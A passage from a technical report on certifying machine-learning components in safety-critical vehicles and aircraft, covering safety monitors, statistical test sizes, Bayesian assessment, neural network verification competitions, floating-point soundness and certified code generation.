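Retraining the detector can change how much its failures overlap with the monitor's. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Bondavalli and Strigini, 2022) found in simulations of automated driving that further training could make the driving network safer but the vehicle less safe. For example, a detector might at first miss 100 pedestrians, of whom the monitor misses five. After retraining, the detector might miss only 50, but these are the harder cases, and the monitor misses 20 of them.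 The carmaker would therefore have to retest the detector and monitor together, even though ASTM expects run-time assurance to make upgrades of the complex function cheaper to approve.

### False alarms and missing fallbacks

A monitor that can brake by itself can also brake for no reason, which is the hazard that needed level D in the braking car. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues simulated a car whose driving network missed an obstacle in the next lane, where it was not in the way. A monitor without lane information stopped the car so often that only one run in ten reached the end of the route. With lane information, the monitor often just released the throttle, and seven runs in ten finished, but the monitor now depended on the network's lane detection.

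Waiting for several measurements to agree also reduces false alarms. Requiring three in a row instead of one adds 0.1 seconds to the delay and 1.7 metres to the switching distance at 60 km/h. The extra measurements help filter out random noise, but not misleading readings that repeat every time, such as those from a metal plate or low bridge. ASTM recommends that designers specify an acceptable false-alarm rate and prevent rapid switching back and forth, which in the car would mean repeatedly applying and releasing the brakes.

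The pattern also fails if there is no safe action to switch to. Full braking is a reasonable response to a solid object 20 metres ahead, but not to an unfamiliar image on a motorway with a lorry close behind. The National Academies suggest slowing down when the vision system cannot identify a distant object, which gives it more time to do so. If the car has a driver, the system can also warn them that emergency braking is off.

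Nagarajan and colleagues conclude that designers must close any gap in coverage by adding a monitor or fallback, or prohibit operation in the conditions left uncovered. Some small unmanned aircraft can end the flight over unpopulated land, but an airliner needs a second way to keep flying. A driverless car whose only fallback is to stop should stay out of tunnels and fast lanes.

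## Testing by statistics: how many cases are enough

Whatever architecture the carmaker chooses, it must show that the finished system misses at most one pedestrian in 10,000 encounters. The most direct way to show this is to run many test encounters and count the misses. A simple formula gives the number of encounters needed, provided that they are independent of each other, resemble those on the road, and all involve the same version of the system.

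### From a failure rate to a number of encounters

Suppose the system misses the pedestrian with probability p in each encounter. The chance of n encounters without a miss is then (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.0001, this chance falls to 5 per cent after about 30,000 encounters. A system that bad would very probably have missed someone by then, so a clean test excludes it with 95 per cent confidence. For any confidence level C, the test needs:

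n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

With C = 0.95 and p = 0.0001, n is 29,956. At this confidence level, 3/p is close enough for most purposes.

The 95 per cent confidence level means that a system whose real miss rate is one in 10,000 or worse would pass the test at most one time in 20. It is not the probability that the system meets its target, which also depends on what the engineers knew about the system before the test.

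If the system misses someone during the test, the same confidence takes more encounters:

| Misses in the test | Encounters needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 29,956 |
| 1 | about 47,400 |
| 2 | about 63,000 |
| 5 | about 105,100 |

The team has to fix the permitted number of misses before testing starts. Suppose it plans to stop after 29,956 encounters without a miss, but to continue to 47,400 if there is one miss. A system whose miss rate is exactly at the limit then has two chances to pass, and does so 7.6 per cent of the time instead of 5.

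Good systems often fail these tests too. A system that misses one pedestrian in 20,000 is twice as good as required, yet has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 29,956 encounters without a miss. The plan that permits five misses raises its chance of passing to 57 per cent but requires a much longer test.

If a car has three such encounters a year, a fleet of 100 test cars would need a century to collect 30,000. Enough data can be collected faster for some other products. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) describes a network that finds the runway in camera images for an autonomous cargo aircraft. This is a level C function, which is allowed to fail in one approach in 10,000. The company's airline flew more than 400 flights a week, so it could record enough landings in about 75 weeks.

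### Failures too rare to test for

For a function that may fail at most once in a billion flight hours, the formula gives three billion failure-free hours. That would take about 340,000 years with one aircraft flying day and night, or about 340 years with 1,000 aircraft.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, the first failure would take 114 years on average to appear. The paper also examines whether engineers could extrapolate a program's reliability from how it improves as they remove bugs. For six experimental programs, finding the last bug that had to be removed would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

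Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar result by a different argument. If assessors know only that a program has run for t hours without failing, it has an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. To give it an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, they would first have to observe a billion. A limit of one failure per billion hours can still make sense, because even at that rate, 1,000 aircraft in service for 30 years would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure.

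Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the formula to the American rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. Showing that self-driving cars cause no more deaths per mile than this takes 275 million miles without a death, or 12.5 years for 100 cars driving around the clock. Estimating their death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury are enough to show that self-driving cars cause no more injuries per mile.

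The highest reliability that testing can demonstrate depends on how much evidence engineers can collect. Other writers often cite Littlewood and Strigini for a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, beyond which testing is useless, but the pair reply in a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), that they never set one. Cheap computers have moved the limit by making very long simulated tests possible. The main doubt about such tests is whether the simulator is realistic and whether the program that marks each result as right or wrong can be trusted.

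### Adding evidence from before the test

An assessor usually knows something about a system before testing it. Bayesian inference can include this knowledge, but it requires a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Nobody can justify a prior in that much detail, and when the test produces few or no failures, the result depends heavily on the prior chosen.

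Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, therefore use conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a confidence θ that the failure rate is at or below an engineering goal ε, which is stricter than the required rate p. Of all the priors that fit this statement, the method picks the one that gives the least favourable result. For a clean test, that prior assumes the system is either exactly at the goal or only just worse than the requirement, since a barely inadequate system is the kind of bad system most likely to survive the test. The confidence that the system meets the requirement is then:

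θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

For the braking car, p is one in 10,000. With a goal of one miss in 100,000, reaching 95 per cent takes:

| Prior confidence in the goal | Clean encounters needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | about 8,300 |
| 50% | about 32,700 |
| 10% | about 57,100 |

A strong prior shortens the test by nearly three-quarters, while a weak one requires a longer test than the classical formula. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for road deaths, where the test required 69 million miles with 90 per cent prior confidence and 476 million with 10 per cent.

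Under this method, a single miss makes the required test much longer. If the assessor regards one miss in ten million as the best rate technically possible, a miss raises the number of encounters needed with the strong prior from 8,300 to about 76,600. This is because the worst-case prior then assumes that a good system would be near that best rate, and such a system would hardly ever have missed anyone.

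So the argument depends on where the 90 per cent comes from. Littlewood and Strigini apply a standard rule to development methods, by which n successes in n earlier projects justify a confidence of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next will succeed. Eight successes would give 90 per cent. But the carmaker would have to know that the new detector resembles the earlier eight and that all eight met the goal of one in 100,000, which takes about 300,000 encounters without a failure for each detector. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior on simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional methods. This approach suits a car with a lidar monitor much better than one that relies on a network alone.

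### Dividing the target and concentrating the tests

Engineers can also shorten the test by dividing the target between two components. If the detector misses one pedestrian in 100, and the monitor misses one in 100 of those, the car misses one in 10,000. Showing a miss rate of one in 100 takes only 299 cases with no misses. But the monitor's 299 cases have to come from the detector's failures, so collecting them takes 29,900 encounters. Dividing the target therefore shortens the test only if engineers can assume that the two components fail independently.

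Butler and Finelli calculated how much depends on that assumption. In their example, three versions of a program vote on an output once a second, and each version fails on one input in a million. The system fails about once in 100 million hours if the versions fail independently, but its chance of failure could be as high as 1 per cent per hour if they do not. Knight and Leveson, whose experiment they cite, ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently.

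Testers can also use importance sampling, which means concentrating on conditions in which failures are likely, then weighting the results by how common those conditions are. Suppose all the misses happen in low sun, which affects one encounter in 100. The target then permits one miss in 100 low-sun encounters, and 299 clean cases are enough to establish that. However, testers still need about 30,000 cases to confirm that the other 99 per cent of encounters add fewer misses than the target allows, because those encounters may contain weaknesses nobody knows about.

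Durand and colleagues used a related method on their runway detector. A program picks the simulated approaches that reveal most about where the detector starts to fail, fits a simple model to the results, and weights each failure by how often its conditions occur. After 33 rounds, the estimate was one failure in about 170 approaches, far above the permitted one in 10,000. The researchers had deliberately stopped early to illustrate what an applicant could do next, such as using the detector only within 2 nautical miles of the runway. Their example varied only the distance and the angle of descent, so it could not have found a failure caused by other conditions, such as wet tarmac.

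### Miles from automated fleets

Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles seemed out of reach in 2016, when Google's test cars had driven 1.3 million. By September 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a driver, according to Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (2026). Waymo calculates that they had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) gives the reduction in its title. Together, these figures imply about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,025 for human drivers, a difference far too large to be chance.

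Studies with other measures also favour Waymo:

- *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a comparison over 7.1 million miles that found 80 per cent fewer crashes with injuries, but only 55 per cent fewer crashes reported to the police.
- *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Claims for bodily injury were 92 per cent lower than for all drivers, and 90 per cent lower than for recent cars with driver assistance.
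- An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety covered about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for people.

There is much less evidence on deaths. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives the American death rate as 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014, so average drivers would have had only three or four deaths in 271 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate is below 1.1 per 100 million miles, a fleet must drive 272 million miles without a death, or 431 million with one.

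Fleet data also arrive after approval, when the public is already exposed to the risk. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe a compromise from earlier research, in which a company starts with a few vehicles and adds more as evidence of safe operation builds up. They also warn that a log that counts failures without separating missed dangers from false alarms can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor tries to be cautious. Classifying the failures is hard because, when a monitor has braked and nothing happened, analysts have to use simulation to work out whether the vehicle would otherwise have crashed.

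### What counts as an independent trial

A camera that takes 12 images of each encounter produces 29,956 images in about 2,500 encounters. Misses in successive images are related, so the images are not separate trials. If each encounter counts as one trial, a test with no misses excludes only miss rates above one in 833. Durand and colleagues had 3,488 test images from nine flights. With no failures, these would exclude failure rates above about one in 1,160 if every image were an independent trial, but only rates above 28 per cent if each flight were one trial.

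Whole encounters can be related too, such as those on the same foggy morning. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give two reasons why failures cluster: conditions can drift into a region where the software fails and stay there, and one failure can corrupt the software's internal state. Their Bayesian calculation lets the assessor include doubt about whether the tests are independent. An assessor who starts with too little confidence in the system can then become less confident as testing continues without failures. In some cases, a test with a few failures gives more confidence than one with none. A likely reason is that a perfect record also fits a system whose failures come in rare, long clusters, whereas a few isolated failures are evidence against clustering.

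### New places and new versions

The formula measures the miss rate under the test conditions. Waymo's record illustrates how much location can matter. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) presents Austin as an exception to the Insurance Institute's overall result.

Zhao and colleagues calculated how many more test miles a car needs when it moves to a new city. The car has driven 69 million miles in city A without a death, enough to support the claim there. If the assessor is 99 per cent confident that city B is no more dangerous, the car needs another 19 million miles in B. At 80 per cent confidence it needs another 170 million, more than twice the original test. It needs more than the original test because the assessor began with 90 per cent confidence in the engineering goal itself for city A, but has only the weaker belief that city B is no worse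 than A.

The same calculation applies to a new software version. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states the stricter rule that a test supports a reliability claim only for the version tested. Under that rule, a carmaker that retrains its detector every three months needs 30,000 new encounters each time. Waymo's 271 million miles also span years of software changes, so they are better evidence about the company's record than about the current version.

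### Bounds from learning theory

Learning theory promises a guarantee without a separate test. A generalisation bound states that, with a given confidence, a network's error rate on new data exceeds its error rate on the training data by no more than a certain amount. The simplest version extends the formula for a clean test. A single function with an error rate of p or more gets n examples right with probability at most (1 − p)ⁿ. But training selects a function because it fits the examples, so the bound has to cover all the functions the network could have become. If there are H of them, a network that makes no training errors needs about:

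n ≥ [ln H + ln(1/(1 − C))] / p

Without the ln H term, the bound gives the familiar 30,000. A small detector with a million weights of 32 bits each can take 2 to the power of 32 million forms, so ln H is about 22 million and the braking car would need about 222 billion independent training pictures. With a million pictures, the bound on the error rate is 2,200 per cent, which is uninformative because no error rate can exceed 100 per cent.

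Sharper bounds use the fact that training tends to reach simple functions, and some of them fall below 100 per cent. But even a bound of 1 per cent would be 100 times too loose for the braking car. These bounds also assume that new pictures come from the same distribution as the training pictures, so they don't apply when conditions change.

For these reasons, a separate test set is far more useful. Durand and colleagues treat their network as a black box and keep a certification set that its developers never see. Because the network is fixed before the test, H is 1 and its logarithm is zero. The advantage shrinks if the developers try several networks on the same set. A carmaker that tests ten versions and submits one that passes needs about 53,000 encounters without a failure for the same confidence.

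### Neuron coverage

Some researchers measure how thoroughly tests exercise the inside of a network, as structural coverage does for ordinary code. Neuron coverage, which Pei, Cao and colleagues introduced in *DeepXplore* (2017), is the share of units whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test image. If the test images activate 700 of a detector's 1,000 units, coverage is 70 per cent. Stricter versions divide each unit's usual range of outputs into bands and require a test image for every band. Testers can then generate images that activate the remaining units or bands.

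High neuron coverage is a poor sign of a good test set. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada and colleagues generated test sets with different levels of coverage. The sets with higher coverage revealed fewer defects and contained images that looked less natural.

This is not surprising, because individual units do not correspond to requirements. For example, a unit that responds to vertical edges is active for a lamp post as well as for a person. A test can also activate all 1,000 units while trying only a tiny share of their 2¹⁰⁰⁰ on-off combinations. A carmaker can still use coverage to look for unusual test images, but 100 per cent neuron coverage would not reduce the number of encounters it needs.

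## Proving properties of a neural network and of the code that runs it

Formal verification covers every input in a stated range, even if there are infinitely many, whereas a test checks only the inputs that testers chose. A program called a verifier tries to prove that a neural network has a property throughout the range, or to find an input that violates it. The draft aviation standard ED-324 deals with the use of such methods, according to EUROCAE's *AI in Aviation* (2025), so applicants may in future be able to submit proofs as evidence.

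### From a property to a proof

A property consists of a condition P on the network's inputs and a condition Q on its outputs. For a network f, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, define the problem as deciding whether:

for every x: if P(x), then Q(f(x))

A network with two inputs and two hidden units is enough to show how a verifier works. Each hidden unit is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which passes on positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0.

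h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
y = h₁ + h₂

P states that both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and Q states that the output y is at most 1.5. The simplest verifiers use bound propagation, which carries the range of possible values through the network layer by layer:

1. x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, and so does x₂ − x₁.
2. Each unit turns negative values into 0, so h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 1.
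3. Their sum y lies between 0 and 2.

This result is true but too loose to prove the property. It allows h₁ and h₂ to equal 1 at the same time, which is impossible, because h₁ is positive only if x₁ is the larger input and h₂ only if x₂ is.

Branch and bound solves this by splitting the problem into cases and recalculating the bounds for each. If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, then h₂ is 0 and h₁ is at most 1, so y is at most 1. If x₂ is larger, the same argument applies with the units swapped. The two cases cover every input, which proves that y never exceeds 1. If one case had remained unproved, the verifier would have split it again. For a false property, such as "y is at most 0.9", the verifier could try the input (1, 0) and report it as a counterexample.

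Sharper bounds can make splitting unnecessary. For any z between −1 and 1, max(0, z) is at most (z + 1)/2. Applying this to both units gives:

y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1

The inputs cancel because the bounds are formulas in x₁ and x₂ instead of plain numbers. The best current tools calculate linear bounds of this kind on graphics processors and split the problem into cases only where the bounds are too loose.

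Splitting can still take too long, because n ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns. Fixing each ReLU as on or off makes the network a linear function, which a computer can analyse quickly. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, explain why this verification problem is NP-complete. Given the pattern that leads to a counterexample, a computer can find the counterexample quickly, but no known algorithm finds the right pattern quickly in every case.

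### A lookup table replaced by 45 networks

Much verification research uses ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its original design looks up advice in a table of more than 2 GB, which may be too large for certified aircraft hardware. Engineers therefore trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 MB. Each network has 300 ReLUs and takes as input the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

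Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, checked ten properties of these networks. Their tool extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities. It starts with values that may violate some of the ReLUs and repairs them one at a time. It splits a ReLU into "on" and "off" cases only after repairing it five times. After splits on about a tenth of the units, tighter bounds often settled all the others. Six of the properties show the range of results:

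| Property | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear" stays within a limit | Proved for 41 networks, no result for 4 | 110 hours |
| In a similar situation, "clear" is never the worst advice | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| If the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the advice is never "clear" | Proved for all 42 networks tested | 8 hours |
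| If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | Proved for the 1 network tested | 5 hours |
| At a large vertical distance, the advice is never a strong turn | No result for the 1 network tested | – |
| At a large vertical distance, after "weak left", the advice is "clear" or "weak left" | False for the 1 network tested | 11 hours |

One of the two false properties failed on 35 networks. The engineers decided that this behaviour was acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so the error was in the property. The counterexample to the other property revealed a real difference from the table. Simulations had already shown this difference, and the engineers planned to correct it by retraining.

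By 2026 these problems had become routine. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools solved all 186 combinations of property and network within the limit of 116 seconds each. Faster hardware accounts for part of this improvement.

### Comparing the networks with the whole table

The ten properties describe only a small part of the table. Researchers from Airbus, the French aerospace laboratory ONERA and other organisations therefore tried to prove that the networks agree with the table everywhere. *CertifAI* (2023), a presentation from ANITI, the AI institute in Toulouse, gives the method and results. The researchers divided the input space into boxes, each covering a small range of every input. A network passes a box if it can give only advice that the table also gives in that box.

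| Networks | Inputs that vary | Boxes | Passed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 (fixed speeds) | 304,000 | 84% | 5 days |
| Limited slope | 3 (fixed speeds) | 304,000 | 92% | 26 minutes |
| Original | 5 | over 36 million | – | more than a year |
| Limited slope | 5 | over 36 million | 92.9% | 3 days |

Developers trained the "limited slope" networks with a limit on how fast the output can change with the input. This limit made verification hundreds of times faster and improved agreement with the table. Developers who want a proof should therefore plan for it before training the network.

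About 7 per cent of the boxes still did not pass. The network may disagree with the table in some of them, and the verifier's bounds may have been too loose in others. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour and colleagues, 2021) therefore proposes a hybrid design in which a conventional component, the safety net, takes over where the networks do not reproduce the table well. A follow-up, *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (Gabreau and colleagues, 2022), arranges the evidence into an argument for the coming aviation standard.

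The safety net uses up some of the memory that the networks save. If it stored the original table entries for 7 per cent of the input space, it would need roughly 140 MB, which is dozens of times as much as the networks need but still far less than 2 GB.

ACAS Xu suits this method for two reasons. The table gives an acceptable answer for every input, so it serves as a complete specification. The system can also find which box its inputs fall in by comparing five numbers with known limits, so it can switch to the safety net exactly when needed. The braking car has neither advantage, since no table lists the right answer for every possible image.

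### What current verifiers can handle

The annual VNN-COMP competition runs verifiers on hardware of equal cost, with a time limit for each problem. The 2025 competition had 8 teams and 25 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 competition had 11 teams with 13 tools, and 30 sets of problems.

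The winner in 2026, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94 per cent. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. Its results varied widely by task:

| Task | Parameters in the network | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Large image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| Simplified object detector (YOLO) | – | 66 of 72 |
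| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 36 of 45, all counterexamples |
| Image classifiers trained to be robust | – | 38 of 60 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |

The difficulty of a verification problem depends on more than network size. The largest network has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN solved every problem for it. Some of those problems allow only a single pixel to change, which leaves most of the network's units fixed. Transformers also contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU.

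The 94 per cent is not an estimate of how often a carmaker would succeed with its own detector, because the people who propose the problems choose networks and time limits that are within reach of current tools. The team behind α,β-CROWN proposed several of the problem sets. The vision transformers have only two or three layers and classify about 60 per cent of ordinary test pictures correctly. The object detector works on images of 52 by 52 pixels. Even SuperSimple, a deliberately simple tool that never splits, solved 46 per cent of all the problems.

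### Errors in the verifiers

A verifier is software and can contain bugs. In the 2026 competition, 8 of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect result:

| Tool | Incorrect results |
|---|---|
| Agate | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
| ACT | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
| CORA | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 |

These counts include both false counterexamples and false proofs. A false counterexample wastes time, but engineers can expose it by running the network on the reported input, whereas a false proof is dangerous because it looks just like a real one. At least some of Agate's errors were false counterexamples, since its author found a last-minute bug that made its counterexamples wrong. It is unclear from the totals how many of the other tools' errors were false proofs.

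The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. They treat a proof as wrong if another tool finds a valid counterexample, so a false proof can go unnoticed when no tool finds one. ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, while the next best tool reported 123. The designers of that set had removed the images with easily found counterexamples, so the results don't show whether ACT's 77 additional proofs are correct. Another set contains hidden counterexamples to catch false proofs, and α,β-CROWN's one incorrect result was on that set.

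The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 problems with no recorded errors. Developers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code. AI has clearly made it much easier to write a competitive verifier, but an assessor would still need a reason to trust the result.

Running two verifiers gives some protection if they do not share a bug. α,β-CROWN and SuperSimple, for example, use the same library to calculate bounds. A better solution is for the verifier to write out its proof so that a small, separate program can check each step, as Lean's kernel does for mathematics. Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal for the competition.

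### Robustness and the real requirement

Most of the competition's image problems concern local robustness. For a given picture x and a small distance ε, the verifier has to prove that every picture x′ within that distance receives the same answer:

for every x′: if |x′ − x| ≤ ε, then f(x′) and f(x) give the same class

Suppose the braking car's detector finds a pedestrian in an image of 52 by 52 pixels, and a verifier proves that it would still find the pedestrian if every colour value changed by up to 2 steps out of 255, up or down. The image has 8,112 colour values with five permitted levels each, so the proof covers about 10 to the power of 5,670 images, far more than anyone could test. But they all show the same person in the same place, so the proof doesn't show whether the detector would find a different pedestrian.

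A robust answer can still be wrong. Local robustness is therefore useful evidence that the network is not sensitive to camera noise, but it does not show how many pedestrians the car misses.

Proof time rises steeply as the region widens. Katz and colleagues checked one ACAS Xu network around the same point at five distances. The proof took 6 seconds at a distance of 0.01, 1,331 seconds at 0.05 and 14,560 seconds at 0.1, which is about 2,400 times as long as at 0.01.

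Developers can train networks so that robustness is easier to prove, but this reduces accuracy. One network in the 2026 competition, trained to withstand pixel changes of up to 2 steps on a 255-step scale, classified 83.5 per cent of small pictures correctly. For 66.0 per cent of the pictures, the answer was correct and a verifier could prove it robust. For changes of up to 8 steps, the figures fell to 57.2 and 35.5 per cent. A carmaker that accepted such a loss would gain protection against small disturbances, but its cars would miss many more pedestrians in ordinary images.

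Some properties are closer to what engineers need. Collins Aerospace contributed networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft components from sensor data. Some of the problems required verifiers to prove that the estimate moves in the right direction when the readings shift, and several tools solved the whole set. Engineers can specify this property because a sensor reading has a physical meaning, unlike a single pixel.

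To verify a network that takes images as input, researchers can use a second network to generate the images. In one set of 21 problems, a generator draws a vehicle from five numbers, one for its distance and four for the surroundings, and another network estimates the distance from the image. A verifier treats the two as a single network and tries to prove that the estimate stays close to the distance given to the generator. The best tools solved 20 of the problems, proving the property in 8 and finding counterexamples in 12.

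This property resembles a real requirement on a camera system, but it applies only to images that the generator can produce. As with other synthetic data, engineers would still have to show that these images represent real road conditions.

### Rounding on the installed computer

Most verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but the installed network rounds its numbers. If a processor keeps three significant digits, it calculates 1,000 + 4 − 1,000 as 0, because 1,004 rounds to 1,000. Subtracting first gives 4. Real processors keep more digits, but a network adds thousands of products, so rounding can still affect the result. The order of the additions can depend on the processor, the software library and even the number of images in a batch.

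Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks whose behaviour changes with the precision of the arithmetic or the order of operations. One classified 98.11 per cent of handwritten digits correctly in 64-bit arithmetic but only 0.11 per cent in 32-bit. All eight well-known verifiers they tested missed the behaviour that depended on precision. Such a network is very unlikely to arise by accident, but a carmaker that buys a trained network from a supplier should consider that it may have been sabotaged.

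Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, examined whether ordinary networks have the same problem. The study used a certifier that other researchers had formally verified. It relies on the Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how fast the gap between two scores can change with the input. If the winning class leads by a margin m, no change of size ε can alter the answer as long as:

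m > L · ε

If the lead is 5, L is 12 and ε is 0.3, the lead can shrink by at most 3.6, so the certifier accepts the picture. This reasoning is correct for exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic Murray found pairs of inputs that the network classified differently even though the certifier had ruled this out. For ordinary networks, the pairs appeared only at distances from about 0.00000004 to 0.000002. A search at the distances people normally use found none.

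Murray then altered the weights so that large numbers cancelled out in exact arithmetic but left rounding errors behind. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent, and the certifier still accepted 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of those, the search found a nearby image that the network classified differently. With an altered network for small colour images, the search refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9 per cent.

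There are two ways to make a proof valid for the installed program. Szász and colleagues recommend a computer that always performs the operations in the same order. A verifier that follows this order, with the same precision and rounding, can calculate reliable bounds. Murray instead calculates how far rounding can move the outputs anywhere in the region and adds this to the required lead. This method takes milliseconds per picture and rejects all the certificates that the search had refuted. It also rejects some valid ones, but only a few outside the colour pictures. A proof assistant has checked the theory, but the certifier is an unverified Python program.

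Both approaches work best when the proof leaves a margin. In the example above, the limit was 1.5 and the verifier proved that the output never exceeds 1. If engineers also prove that rounding changes the output by at most 0.001, the installed program stays within the limit.

Borderline cases remain difficult for the competition's organisers. In 2026 they ran every reported counterexample on one fixed version of the software. If an output violated the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that reported it received its points, but the counterexample could not overturn another tool's proof.

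Quantisation, which stores the weights in a more compact number format, can also change a network's outputs, so a proof about the original network does not automatically apply to the quantised one. Verifying the quantised network directly is no easier in principle, since Alsmann and colleagues show that the problem remains NP-complete. With fixed-point formats, however, engineers can calculate a limit on the rounding error.

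### From the trained model to certified code

Engineers usually train a network in Python with large libraries that nobody has certified for aircraft or cars. They then have to turn the trained network into a program that meets the ordinary software standards, starting with an exact description of the network.

Most verifiers read networks in the ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) format. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that ONNX has no formal definition of what its operations compute. Its documentation describes convolution, the main operation in many image networks, in a single sentence without a formula, and refers readers to other software for details of some operations. Two programs could therefore read the same file and calculate slightly different functions, and a proof about one might not hold for the other. A working group is preparing a version for safety-related systems, but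 this work was at an early stage in 2025. The competition's language for writing properties had a similar weakness until 2026, when a new version introduced a formal grammar.

The next step is to generate the code. ANITI describes ACETONE, a tool that translates a trained network into plain C. Each layer becomes a separate loop, so an engineer can trace the code back to the description of the network. In *Thinking the Certification Process of Embedded ML-Based Aeronautical Components Using AIDGE*, Perotto, Fernandes Pires and colleagues present AIDGE, a larger French platform that also imports networks and generates code from them.

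Engineers then test whether the code reproduces the model by giving both the same inputs and comparing the outputs. For ACETONE, the largest differences were around one millionth. Such tests should easily reveal a mistake like swapping the rows and columns of a weight matrix, which would change almost every output. They are less likely to reveal an overflow that occurs only for extreme values, so testers should include such values deliberately. Because the tests cover only a sample of inputs, they cannot replace a proven limit on the rounding error.

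Classical tests are more useful for the generated code than for the network's behaviour, because the code has a clear requirement to compute the function in the description.

The program must also finish on time. Measuring how long it takes is not enough, because a slower run may still occur, so engineers calculate an upper limit called the worst-case execution time. Networks are well suited to this because they perform nearly the same operations for every input. The style of the code still matters a great deal, as ANITI's comparison of three code generators on an ACAS Xu network shows:

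| Code generator | Measured time (million cycles) | Calculated upper limit (million cycles) |
|---|---|---|
| ACETONE | 0.53 | 6.1 |
| uTVM | 0.68 | 6.8 |
| Keras2c | 1.10 | 36.8 |

The measurements are for a faster type of processor than the limits, so the two columns are not directly comparable. Keras2c does badly in the last column because its code selects each layer's function through a pointer. The analysis program cannot determine which layer a call refers to, so it uses the time of the slowest layer of that type for every call.

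Image networks need far more time. For CifarNet, a small image classifier, ACETONE's upper limit was 3 billion cycles. At a billion cycles per second, one image could take up to 3 seconds, but the braking car has only a tenth of a second. A real detector would therefore need several processors or a special accelerator working in parallel. In 2023, ANITI still listed timing analysis for such hardware as future work.

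## Checking the hybrid as a whole

A car's software can produce wrong conclusions even when its detector is well tested, its code reproduces that detector exactly and its braking rule has full MC/DC coverage. The remaining problems arise where the network turns pixels into the symbols that the rules use. Wrong symbols lead to wrong conclusions, and a symbol may also mean something other than its name suggests.

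### From wrong symbols to wrong conclusions

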